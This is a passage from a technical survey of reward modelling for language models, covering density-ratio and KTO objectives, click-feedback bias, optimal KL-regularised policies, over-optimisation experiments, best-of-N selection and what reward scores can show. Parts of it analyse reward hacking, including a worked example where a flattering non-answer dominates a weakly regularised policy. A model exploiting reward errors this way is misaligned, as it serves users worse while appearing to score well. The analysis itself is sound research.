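$$-\big[\lambda_D\,\eta-\lambda_U(1-\eta)\big]\;\sigma\big(\beta(r-z_0)\big),$$

where $r$ is the log ratio of policy to reference and $z_0$ is a reference point. The bracket doesn't depend on $r$. If it is positive, training pushes the response up without limit, and if it is negative, down. The weights therefore set the approval rate that a response must exceed for KTO to favour it. With equal weights, that rate is 50%, and in data with ten undesirable examples for each desirable one, almost everything would go down. A $\lambda_D$ of 10 lowers the bar to 9.1%, the average rate in the data, and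 15 lowers it to 6.3%.

The bar is the same for every prompt, and so is $z_0$ within each small batch of examples. With the approval rates in the padding table, the recommended weights put the bar between 50% and 60%. KTO would push writing answers up and coding answers down, whether short or padded, so it would separate short from padded answers only weakly. This may be why KTO also fell below the starting model in the test with mismatched prompts.

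The weights have large effects even on balanced data. In *KTO*'s experiments, halving $\lambda_D$ cut the score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 30.5, and doubling it cut the score on school mathematics from 53.5 to 43.0. *KTO* suggests weighting undesirable examples more heavily where avoiding bad outputs matters most, as with toxicity.

The dependence on a single approval rate is explicit in methods that estimate the density ratio directly. In *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, Higuchi and Suzuki (2025) train the policy towards the distribution of approved responses. They prove that the policy reaches this distribution with enough data, without assuming Bradley-Terry or any other preference model. But they do assume that raters approve the same fraction $t$ of the reference policy's responses to every prompt. This is also an assumption about human preferences, and it is doubtful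 if coding answers please fewer people than writing answers.

In *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) keep the assumption in a more stable version of the method. This version never makes a response more than $1/t$ times as probable as it is under the reference policy, so with $t=0.6$ the limit is 1.67. Suppose users always approve a certain coding answer but approve only 30% of coding answers overall. That answer is then 3.3 times as common among approved coding answers as under the reference policy, which exceeds the limit.

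Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that approval rates may vary by prompt in both of their datasets. They point out that the method still works well on both and that the results hardly depend on the value of $t$. Varying $t$ is only a limited check, because it changes one rate for all prompts together and leaves the differences between prompts unchanged. They propose estimating a separate rate for each prompt with a small model, which would address the problem directly.

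### When only some users click

So far, every response had a rating. In real products most users never give one, and those who do are not a random sample. Let $A(y)$ be the chance that a user is satisfied with a response, and let $c_+(y)$ and $c_-(y)$ be the chances that a satisfied and a dissatisfied user click. Among the ratings that arrive, the log-odds of a thumbs-up are

$$\log\frac{A(y)}{1-A(y)}+\log\frac{c_+(y)}{c_-(y)}.$$

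If 1% of satisfied users and 5% of dissatisfied users click, the second term is −1.61, and a product that satisfies 83% of its users gets a thumbs-up in 49% of its ratings. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system in which 34% of the feedback was positive although the estimated true rate was 83%. For a single pair of click rates to explain that gap, dissatisfied users would have to click about 9.5 times as often as satisfied ones.

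A constant shift is harmless for ranking, like the other overall corrections. But people may click more readily about some faults than others. Suppose, in the running example, that users who dislike the padded answer *b* are only mildly annoyed and click 1% of the time, while users who dislike *a* or *c* still click 5% of the time:

| Response | Satisfied users | Log-odds of satisfaction | Log-odds in ratings, same click rates | Log-odds in ratings, mild annoyance at *b* |
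|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, accurate and short | 80% | 1.39 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| *b*, accurate and padded | 60% | 0.41 | −1.20 | 0.41 |
| *c*, wrong | 20% | −1.39 | −3.00 | −3.00 |

Fewer users are satisfied with the padded answer than with *a*, but it scores highest in the last column because few people bother to complain about padding.

Meta's heart classifier has a slightly different problem, because Han and colleagues label every message without a heart as 0. Its target is the log-odds of $A(y)\,c_+(y)$, the chance that a user is satisfied and also presses the heart. When that chance is small, doubling the chance that a satisfied user clicks adds 0.69 to the target, the same as doubling the number of satisfied users. Messages containing "bye" may have received more hearts because users liked them more or because the end of a conversation is a natural moment to leave one, and the reward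 is the same in both cases.

The ratings can't settle such questions. Suppose that 0.8% of answers to some kind of prompt get a thumbs-up and 1% get a thumbs-down. The following explanations fit equally well:

| Satisfied users | Satisfied users who click | Dissatisfied users who click |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 5% |
| 44% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 4% | 1.25% |

Two observed rates are not enough to determine three unknowns. A common remedy is to group interactions by topic, assume that clicking is unrelated to satisfaction within each topic, and weight each topic by its share of all traffic. This is the same as choosing the middle row for every topic. It corrects for some topics attracting more clicks than others, but not for unhappy users clicking more than satisfied ones.

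Morandi and Viswanathan instead add rough prior knowledge about the click rates. They tested this on simulated clicks and treated GPT-4's ratings as the truth. As they made dissatisfied users up to 30 times as likely to click, their estimate of overall satisfaction was off by 4 to 13 percentage points, compared with 25 to 43 for the plain average and 22 to 33 for similar models without the prior knowledge.

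An operator can't tell from the feedback alone how much more readily unhappy users click than happy ones. Thumbs-down outnumber thumbs-up by the same factor, 1.25, in all three rows of the table, so that ratio can't distinguish the rows. The operator needs outside evidence, for example from asking a random sample of users directly.

Products that record only hearts or copies can learn from positive and unlabelled data, but they need a base rate from another source to estimate the probability of approval. Nakajima and Sugiyama introduce that rate only when someone uses the classifier, which suits companies that must delete user data after training. They explain that the rate is hard to get because some of the positives could always be mistaken for negatives. The data give only an upper limit, which is the smallest ratio of a response's share of the pool to its share of the approved responses.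 In the running example, *a* sets the limit at 0.2/0.308, or 0.65, while the true rate is 0.52. The limit equals the true rate only if there is a response that raters always approve.

When clicks are voluntary, the usual methods also assume that every satisfied user is equally likely to click. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) reject this assumption in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. People often copy a good factual answer into a document but rarely copy a casual conversational reply, however much they like it. An uncopied conversational reply is therefore more likely to have pleased its reader than an uncopied factual answer.

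The method trains one network to predict whether the user is satisfied and another to predict whether the user is in a mood to act. The user copies a response only if both are true. Suppose the networks give an uncopied response a 60% chance of satisfaction and a 50% chance of action. The chance of no copy was then 70%, including a 30% chance that the user was satisfied but not in a mood to act. Since 30/70 is about 43%, the method counts the response as 43% positive and 57% negative, updates both networks, and repeats.

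Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is unbiased if these percentages are right, and they report more accurate reward models on three datasets with simulated clicks. But the percentages are hard to get right. The chance of a copy is the product of the two networks' outputs, so 60% and 50% predict the same copies as 50% and 60%, or as 90% and 33%. The loss treats the two networks symmetrically, so swapping their outputs wouldn't change how well they fit. Something other than the clicks has to determine which network measures satisfaction, such as the networks' starting values or a set of direct ratings.

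## What happens when a policy is optimised against the estimate

Once a reward model exists, training a policy on it uses only the scores, whatever mixture of opinions, pools and click rates lies behind them. Under the usual KL-regularised objective, the best policy has a closed form, which makes it possible to work out where each target leads. Fix one prompt and write the objective as a single sum:

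$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominators on the right don't add up to 1. Let $Z$ be their total, and divide each by it to get a proper distribution $\pi^*$:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

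The policy affects only the last term, which is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof.

A prompt offset has no effect on this policy. Adding $c(x)$ to every score multiplies both $e^{r/\beta}$ and $Z$ by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, which cancels. The offset also makes no difference when the network is too small to represent $\pi^*$, because it changes every policy's average reward by the same amount.

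### The best policy under each target

If the target is a log density ratio and $\beta=1$, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p_+(y)/p_-(y)$. The table shows this policy for the running example, where the reference policy is the original pool and the positives are approved draws from it.

| Negatives in the reward's training data | *a*, accurate and short | *b*, accurate and padded | *c*, wrong | Approval rate | KL from the pool |
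|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no training) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 52% | 0 |
| All draws from the pool | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 62% | 0.10 |
| Disapproved draws | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 68% | 0.32 |
| The weak model's outputs | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 67% | 0.32 |
| The terse model's outputs | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 59% | 0.44 |

When the terse model's outputs are the negatives, the policy moves furthest from the pool and gains the least approval. Raters still approve more often than before, because wrong answers fall from 30% to 4%. Someone who watched only the approval rate would see this improvement but miss that the best answer has almost disappeared and that the terse model itself would have satisfied 60% of raters.

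The second row is exactly the distribution of approved responses. At $\beta=1$, training imitates the positives whenever the negatives have the same distribution as the reference policy, because those two distributions then cancel. A smaller $\beta$ moves the policy further from the reference than imitation would, while $\beta=2$ moves it less far. This reward is the logarithm of the approval probability $A(y)$ plus a constant, so the best policy at $\beta=1/k$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,A(y)^k$. That is the distribution of responses that $k$ independent raters would all approve. With two raters, the shares are 0.40, 0.56 and 0.04, and with ten, the share of *a* is 0.88.

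When disapproved draws are the negatives, training overshoots even at $\beta=1$, because it multiplies the reference probability by the odds of approval. These odds equal $A+A^2+A^3+\dots$, the average number of raters who approve a response before one doesn't. The odds for *a*, *b* and *c* are 4, 1.5 and 0.25. A response that everyone approves has infinite odds, so it gets all of the policy's probability at any $\beta$.

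### Training as Bayesian updating

The closed form looks like Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the whole procedure is best understood this way. Maximising $J$ is then variational inference, which means fitting a tractable distribution to a posterior that is hard to sample from.

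When the reward compares approved responses with all draws, the best policy at $\beta=1$ is literally the distribution of responses given that a rater approves, with $A(y)$ as the likelihood of approval. You could sample from it without any training by drawing responses from the pool and showing each to a rater until one is approved. For other rewards, this interpretation is more of a convention, because quantities such as the odds of 4 for response *a* aren't the probability of any event.

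Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian view to explain why the objective includes a KL term. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. They call this *distribution collapse* and stress that it would happen even if the reward were perfect. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly treats the penalty as setting the strength of the update, with a large $\beta$ corresponding to weak evidence. Neither interpretation determines which $\beta$ to use, and Korbak and colleagues list this as a limitation of the Bayesian view.

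### Methods that use the ratio directly

Under the formula behind POLAR, the reward model that recognises authors, every policy $\pi$ is the best policy for the reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, up to an offset that depends only on the prompt. This reward is called the policy's *implicit reward*. DPO trains the implicit reward with the pairwise loss, and so fits a density ratio with the policy itself as the numerator. Trained on the engineer's pairs of approved and disapproved responses at $\beta=1$, DPO would end at the same 0.49, 0.46 and 0.05 as the two-stage procedure.

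This agreement holds only if the reward network and the policy network can both represent the truth. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) analyses the other cases, assuming Bradley-Terry judges and unlimited data. If only the policy is too simple, RLHF finds the best policy available and DPO may not. If only the reward model is too simple, DPO finds the best policy and RLHF may not. The paper also constructs a task with limited data where only $k$ of $d$ features matter. With $n$ samples, DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, while the error of RLHF's reward learning is at most of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. Ignoring constants, these bounds favour RLHF only while $n$ is below about $d^2/(k\log d)$.

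DPO trains only the gap between two implicit rewards, so both can fall as long as the rejected one falls faster. Practitioners do see chosen responses become less likely during training. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, address this with a method called NCA, for data in which each response has a numerical score. A classifier estimates whether a single response came from the reference policy or from the best policy, with the scores serving as weights in place of samples from the latter. Its target is

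$$\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x),$$

which has no free offset. If the scores are log-odds of approval and $\beta=1$, the targets for *a*, *b* and *c* are 0.90, −0.08 and −1.87, so *b* should become slightly less common although most raters approve it.

The guarantee assumes unlimited model capacity and correct scores. GPT-4 rated NCA's answers better than DPO's 59% of the time. NCA scored higher than DPO on one benchmark (7.52 against 7.34) and slightly lower on another (90.3 against 90.6).

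Direct density-ratio optimisation, the method of Higuchi and Suzuki, aims at the approved distribution itself. Given its single approval rate $t$ for all prompts, the ratio of disapproved to approved follows from the policy alone:

$$\frac{p_-(y)}{p_+(y)}=\frac{1}{1-t}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}-t\right)\quad\text{when }\pi=p_+.$$

The method fits this expression to labelled responses with a logistic loss. It matched or beat KTO and BCO on four of five benchmarks, and did about as well as DPO on paired data even though it discarded the pairing. In the running example, even a policy that matched the approved distribution exactly would give a wrong answer 12% of the time.

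The ratio has no upper limit, and training produced sudden spikes in the gradient. Higuchi and Suzuki suppress the spikes by transforming the loss, but Takahashi and colleagues point out that this invalidates the proof that the policy reaches its target. Takahashi and colleagues instead fit the bounded ratio $p_+/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Their error bound no longer includes a factor of one over the square of the smallest probability of any approved response, which is extremely large for long texts. However, both bounds concern squared differences between probabilities, which are tiny for long answers under almost any policy.

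In experiments with one labelled response per prompt, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model beat GPT-4 Turbo's answers 17.3% of the time after training with the bounded density-ratio method, 15.7% after the original density-ratio method and 9.3% after KTO. The bounded and original methods performed equally well when the data contained a good and a bad response to every prompt.

*BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds safety labels to the same framework by subtracting a penalty $C$ from the reward of every unsafe response. This multiplies the response's weight in the best policy by $e^{-C/\beta}$. If *c* were unsafe and $C$ were 3, the share of *c* under the approved-against-disapproved reward would drop from 5% to 0.2%. The method matches the policy's ratios to those of this best policy. Its guarantee holds only if judgements of helpfulness follow the Bradley-Terry model and the data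 cover every pair.

In practice a large $C$ made training unstable, so Nguyen and colleagues swapped the labels when only the preferred response was unsafe, and dropped pairs in which both were unsafe. After the swap, the safe response is the preferred one in every pair with one safe and one unsafe response, and the best gap is infinite, as with edited pairs. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the procedure they ran. On two small models, the procedure improved both helpfulness and harmlessness over three earlier safety methods, according to automatic scorers. A penalty of 30 worked best in their test, and penalties of 40 or more made the smaller model less harmless.

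### Outside the data

All these targets are ratios of two densities. In regions with no positives or negatives, the ratio is zero over zero, and the loss has no term to correct the network's output. The network still returns a number there, based on whatever the new response resembles.

We can extend the running example with a fourth response, *d*, that flatters the user and answers nothing. The pool produces it once in a million draws, so it never appeared in the training data. The reward model has learned the correct log-odds of approval for the other three responses but gives *d* a score of 3, against 1.39 for *a*. At $\beta=1$, the best policy produces *d* about once in 80,000 answers. At $\beta=0.1$, the exponential multiplies its probability by $e^{30}$ before normalising, and *d* makes up 98% of the policy's output. The reward model's average error on the pool is the same negligible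 amount in both cases.

A reward that compares approved responses with all draws offers some protection against mistakenly high scores. In the example, its maximum is 0.65, so a score of 3 must be an error, and a developer who knows the base rate can cap the reward there. With that cap, the policy gives *d* less than once in 10,000 answers, even at $\beta=0.1$.

DPO has a different weakness. A policy that produces *d* 90% of the time and divides the rest among *a*, *b* and *c* in the right proportions has the same loss on the training pairs as one that never produces *d*. Only the starting point and the way the network generalises keep training from arriving at the first policy.

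In the closed form, a response to which the reference policy gives zero probability keeps zero probability. In *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025), Lv, Sun and colleagues conclude from this that RLHF only amplifies what a base model can already do. But a language model gives almost every text some positive probability, and the example of *d* shows that a small probability does little to restrain a policy when $\beta$ is low.

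### Measured over-optimisation

*Over-optimisation* means that the reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. Experimenters usually measure it by using a large "gold" model in place of human judges. They train a smaller proxy reward model on the gold model's labels, optimise a policy against the proxy and score the results with the gold model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2022 that the gold reward first rises with the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy and later declines.

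In a simple case, the square root follows from the closed form. If the scores of the reference policy's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplying the curve by $e^{r/\beta}$ shifts it towards higher scores by $\sigma^2/\beta$. The divergence is then $K=\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, so the gain in reward is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The amount of preference data sets a second limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a bell curve. Comparisons then say nothing about responses that nobody compared, and $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most

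$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, moving further from the reference policy can't raise this ceiling, though it can still lead to over-optimisation. With $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 37%.

Peak gold reward grew just as slowly in the experiments of Aouad and colleagues, even though real networks can generalise from one response to another, which independence rules out. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, and picked from 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for $\log M$ and 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. They reweighted fixed samples and trained no policy,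 so a response like *d* could take over only if it was already among the samples.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies on creative writing. Their judges write a verdict on two stories instead of scoring each one, and the verdicts are used for *online DPO*, in which the current policy generates new pairs throughout training. A 32-billion-parameter gold model rated the policies on the Elo scale used in chess. One policy, trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasons before its verdict, peaked at 803 and ended at 501. A gap of that size normally means the final policy would lose to its peak version about 85% of the time. Across eight matched settings, policies lost an average of 130 points from peak to finish with reasoning judges and 60 with judges that answer immediately.

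The reasoning judges were more accurate on held-out human stories at every size, yet the other judges produced the higher peak in seven of the eight settings. In a separate test, training against a judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than training against a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. Accuracy on a fixed pool is a poor guide to scores on the responses that optimisation will find.

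Weakening the penalty from $\beta=0.1$ to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122, so looser policies scored higher within that range. However, the gold model is itself a learned judge from the same model family. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare the best outputs from the two kinds of judge, the supposedly better side won only 42 of 80 comparisons.

Decline does not always begin at the same divergence from the reference policy. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports training without a penalty for diverging from that policy. At similar divergences, a 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised severely, while a smaller and a larger model from the same family did not immediately collapse.

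### Selecting the best of N instead

A developer can also leave the policy unchanged, sample $N$ responses and return the one with the highest score. This method uses only the order of the scores. In the running example with four samples, it returns *a* 59% of the time, whether the reward's negatives were disapproved draws or all draws. KL-regularised training gave different policies for these two rewards because the gaps between their scores differ. Sampling this way does not reduce the harm from errors in the order. With the reward that used the terse model's outputs, it returns *b* 94% of the time.

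Selection also cannot make any response more than $N$ times as probable as it is under the reference policy, so the best of 16 returns *d* at most 16 times in a million, however high its score. If ties never occur, the divergence from the reference policy is $\log N-(N-1)/N$, which is 1.8 nats at $N=16$ and 8.0 at $N=8{,}192$. Selection requires generating $N$ responses for every answer.

Aouad and colleagues applied both procedures to the same proxies, using reweighted samples to stand in for KL-regularised training. The peak gold reward followed the same law under both, with nearly the same fit, so distorted gaps seem to have mattered little. However, their proxies all learned from comparisons within one pool, where the gaps are most trustworthy.

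### New data in every round

Developers often respond to over-optimisation by collecting new preference data on the improved policy's outputs. This covers the kinds of output the policy now produces, but it can also change what the reward model is estimating.

Suppose a developer keeps the approved responses from the first round as positives and samples new negatives from the current policy each round. The penalty is still measured against the original pool, $\beta$ is 1, and each round trains to the optimum. The first round ends at the approved distribution, 0.31, 0.58 and 0.12. In the second round the positives and negatives have the same distribution, so every response scores 0 and the optimal policy is the original pool. The third round then repeats the first. Updating the reference policy to match the negatives each round prevents this alternation, because the reference and negative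 distributions cancel and the approved distribution remains the optimum.

Judged pairs are safer, since a consistent Bradley-Terry judge yields the same scores with any pool of responses, but a divided population of raters does not. If 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, a reward model fitted to comparisons from a uniform pool scores B highest. One round of policy training at $\beta=1$ then cuts the share of C to 11%. The order of A and B reverses once C's share falls below one fifth, so a reward model fitted to new comparisons from the trained policy scores A above B, even though the raters and responses are the same.

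Changing the pool of responses during training can also help. Shi and colleagues show that when the reward model and the policy are both too simple, to the same degree, online DPO can beat both RHLF and ordinary DPO. Its pairs come from the current policy, so its imperfect fit is most accurate for the responses the policy is most likely to produce. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes evidence that retraining reward models with new human feedback slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains in each round.

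### Win rate as the measure of success

If the reward can't be trusted as a measure of the policy it trained, the policy has to be evaluated another way. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that preference data support only one kind of evaluation. They impose two conditions. For a single prompt, response and opposing response, the evaluation must rise with the probability that judges prefer the response. For a mixture of prompts, responses or opposing responses, the evaluation must be the average of the evaluations of the parts, weighted by how common they are.

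Any policy is a mixture of single responses, so the second condition reduces every case to the single-response cases that the first condition covers. The only possibility left is the average of $h(\omega(y\succ y'))$ over prompts, the policy's responses and the opponent's, for some increasing function $h$. When $h(\omega)=\omega$, this average is the ordinary win rate. Against the original pool, the best policy wins 64% of comparisons when the reward's negatives were disapproved draws, 58% when they were all draws and 56% when they were the terse model's outputs.

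Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs fails the second condition because it gives weight to responses that the policy may never produce. The DPO loss fails it for the same reason, so it doesn't distinguish a good policy from one that answers *d* nine times in ten. Zhang and Ranganath recommend using win rate rather than loss to choose which version of a model to keep.

The argument does not specify $h$ or the opponent, and the choice of either can change which policy ranks first. The averaging condition also gives no credit for variety, because an average over responses is highest when the policy always gives the single best one. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94% of the stories from a highly rated policy began with the same line.

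Experiments by Zhang and Ranganath also show limits to what any analysis of targets can predict. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to maximise several versions of the win rate under a KL penalty. With $\beta=0.001$ on one dataset, a learned Bradley-Terry reward produced a policy that beat the original model 70% of the time. When they replaced the learned reward with the judge that had labelled the data and also measured the win rates, the policy won 42% of the time. Across all their runs, the reduction in training loss predicted the win rate better than the choice of $h$, $\beta$ or judge did.

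## What can be read from a reward score

Besides training on reward scores, developers use them to filter datasets, to set thresholds for what to show a user, and as evidence of what people value. Each use relies on some property of the scores, such as their zero point or the size of the differences between them, that the training data may not determine.

### Rewards that fit the same data

A quantity is *partially identifiable* if several values of it remain possible even with unlimited data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) analyse how far this applies to rewards by treating a data source as a function $f$ from the true reward to the data it generates. If $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$, no training method can use that data to tell the two rewards apart. They treat a use of the reward, such as finding the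 best policy, as another function $g$. The data are sufficient for that use if any two rewards that generate the same data also give the same value of $g$.

Their theorems concern agents that act over many steps. For single answers to a prompt, the same reasoning gives the following:

| Data, in unlimited supply | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry choices between answers to one prompt | Adding an offset for each prompt |
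| Error-free choices between answers to one prompt | Any change that keeps the order within each prompt |
| Error-free choices between lotteries over those answers | Adding an offset for each prompt, or multiplying a prompt's scores by a positive number |
| Approvals, or Bradley-Terry choices with a "none of these" option | None |

Judges who make Bradley-Terry errors therefore reveal more than perfect judges, as they did in best-of-N data. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the errors. Suppose the raters in the running example read more carefully, so that the log-odds of every choice double. They now prefer *a* to *b* 88% of the time instead of 73%, and the learned gap grows from 0.98 to 1.96, although neither answer has changed.

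### What each claim needs

The safest claim is that one response to a prompt scores higher than another because raters prefer it. This claim requires that the target set by the training data rank the two responses in that order, and that the network be able to tell them apart. The first condition failed when the terse model's outputs were used as negatives, and the padded answer ranked first. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports that rewording two responses without changing their meaning can also reverse their order.

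A claim about the size of a gap between reward scores needs more evidence than choice frequencies, which measure how reliably raters agree and not how much the difference matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares a correction that fixes an obvious spelling error with one that replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Nearly everyone prefers the corrected version in both cases, so a Bradley-Terry model gives both corrections about the same gap. Pukdee and colleagues found that the gap also depends on $N$ in best-of-N data.

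A score of zero has no special meaning in a model trained only on pairs, because the offset for each prompt is arbitrary. A filter that keeps only positive scores might therefore discard every answer to a legal question, including the best one.

Comparisons across prompts need a common scale as well as a common zero. Whitfill and Slocum describe a choice between two language models. The first fixes a critical medical error on one prompt, which is worth 100 units to the developer. The second has better wording on two other prompts, worth 0.2 units each. The second is better on two of the three prompts, but the first is far more valuable. They prove that no algorithm that uses only choices between answers can always find the model the developer would prefer, even if those choices contain no errors.

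If errors in people's choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, choice frequencies would reveal how large the gaps between responses are, and the theorem would not apply. But most datasets contain only one comparison of any two responses, so there is no frequency to measure. Training still has to trade off a better fit on some examples against a worse fit on others. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that the loss rose on 27% of them, although the average loss fell.

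Scores from two reward models are even harder to compare. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports the scores that ten published reward models gave every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two versions of one developer's model, with the same base model and size, had average scores of −30.4 and −9.3, so a score of −15 would be well above average in the first version but well below average in the second. The first version's scores also had 12 times the variance.

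Comparing ranks avoids the problem of units, but the models' rankings also differ. For about 7,500 Wikipedia topics, the average Kendall rank correlation between two models was 0.55, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no association. On average, two models therefore ordered roughly 22% of topic pairs differently. All but one of these models were in the top 20 of the same leaderboard, so this is another case where models with similar benchmark results give different rewards.

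Claims about what raters value are the hardest to support. Raters can split evenly between two responses even when one has a much higher average benefit, as in the earlier example of a small minority who cared greatly about one special response. Halpern and colleagues point out that, even with only two responses, choice probabilities can reliably identify the one with the higher average benefit only if those probabilities are a linear function of the difference in benefit.

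### Near-certain preferences

Gaps between scores are least reliable where raters nearly always agree, because a small error in the estimated preference probability $p$ then produces a large error in the log-odds. The slope of the log-odds with respect to $p$ is $1/(p(1-p))$, which is 4 at $p=0.5$ and about 1,000 at $p=0.999$. With 1,000 comparisons of the same two responses, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.06 at an even split, 0.3 at 99% agreement and 1.0 at 99.9%.

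Labelling mistakes have a similar effect. If 1% of labels flip at random, the log-odds of a true preference of 73% fall by only about 0.02. A true preference of 99.9% appears in the labels as 98.9%, and its log-odds fall from 6.9 to 4.5. Even a unanimous preference would have log-odds of only 4.6.

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show how these errors spread to other pairs. Suppose the data compare A with C and C with B, but never A with B. A Bradley-Terry model adds the log-odds of the two known preferences to predict the third, so

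$$\frac{\partial P(A\succ B)}{\partial P(A\succ C)}=\frac{P(A\succ B)\,\big(1-P(A\succ B)\big)}{P(A\succ C)\,\big(1-P(A\succ C)\big)}.$$

The denominator is tiny when A nearly always beats C. In their example, the data have A beating C 99% of the time and C beating B 2% of the time. One trained model learns 99.99% for the first preference and another learns 98.01%, a difference that accuracy on the training pairs would not detect. The first model predicts that A beats B 99.5% of the time, and the second predicts 50%. (The paper prints 96% for the first, but its formula gives 99.5%.)

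Xu and Kankanhalli also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of the examples, and the researchers varied how often the second beat the third. The model's preference between the first and third, which the data never compared, jumped from near 0 to near 1 after fairly small changes in that rate. Some of the jumps occurred where the formula doesn't predict them. The researchers suspect that existing biases in the language model and difficulties in optimisation are the cause.

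A penalty on large scores makes the gaps between scores more stable but smaller than the data imply. Xu and Kankanhalli describe this as a choice between representing strong preferences faithfully and predicting other preferences robustly. They find that rankings of three or more responses are less sensitive than pairs, though such rankings cost more to collect.

### Letting raters reject every candidate

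One way to give the score a zero is to ask raters a slightly different question. In Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, raters can choose one of the candidate responses or reject them all. Economists call the second possibility an *outside option*. If its score is fixed at 0, the standard model of such choices gives

$$P(\text{choose } y_i)=\frac{e^{r(y_i)}}{1+\sum_j e^{r(y_j)}},\qquad P(\text{reject all})=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{r(y_j)}}.$$

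Dividing the first probability by the second leaves $e^{r(y_i)}$, so the score is the log-odds of choosing a response over rejecting everything. With a single candidate, the model reduces to an approval classifier. In the running example, the scores are again 1.39, 0.41 and −1.39. A rater who sees *b* and *c* picks *b* 55% of the time, *c* 9% and neither 36%, whereas ordinary pairs would show only that *b* is usually chosen over *c*.

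A positive score now means that raters would choose the response more often than reject it. But the threshold for choosing a response differs by prompt, as Rho and Lee acknowledge, because people accept flaws in a poem that they would not accept in a factual answer. A poem and a medical answer that both score 1 exceed their own thresholds by the same amount, but they may not be equally good.

The zero also depends on keeping the rejections in their natural proportion. Discarding half of them would add 0.69 to every score. The base-rate correction can undo this shift if the developer knows how many were discarded.

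Rho and Lee tested the idea with a small language model that continued film reviews. They used a sentiment classifier in place of human judgement and turned its scores into choices with random noise of exactly the form that the reward model assumes. Across 1,000 prompts, they counted the answers that the reward model accepted but the classifier scored as unacceptable. They found 104 with one sample per prompt and 210 when the reward model picked the best of 32. Picking the highest score favours responses that the reward model has overrated, and a larger set contains more of them.

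Their remedy is to raise the threshold with the number of samples. Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of scores below $\tau$ on prompts where the language model rarely produces an acceptable answer. The new threshold $\tau_N$ solves

$$F(\tau_N)^N=F(0),$$

so the best of $N$ samples is as likely to fail the new threshold as a single sample was to fail the old one. The threshold was 0.26 for four samples and 0.75 for 32. Generating two batches of 16, with a check after each, reduced the false acceptances from 210 to 63, while the average true score fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. Real raters won't follow the assumed noise so exactly, so these figures are probably optimistic.

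### Ratings, prices and calibration

The outside option fixes the zero but does not record how strongly people feel. Whitfill and Slocum collected that information by asking how much of a fixed budget people would pay to replace one response with the other. With $w$ as the stated price of moving from $y$ to $y'$, they minimise

$$\big(r(x,y')-r(x,y)-w\big)^2.$$

This makes the gaps comparable across prompts. It still leaves the prompt offset free, because the loss contains only a difference of scores.

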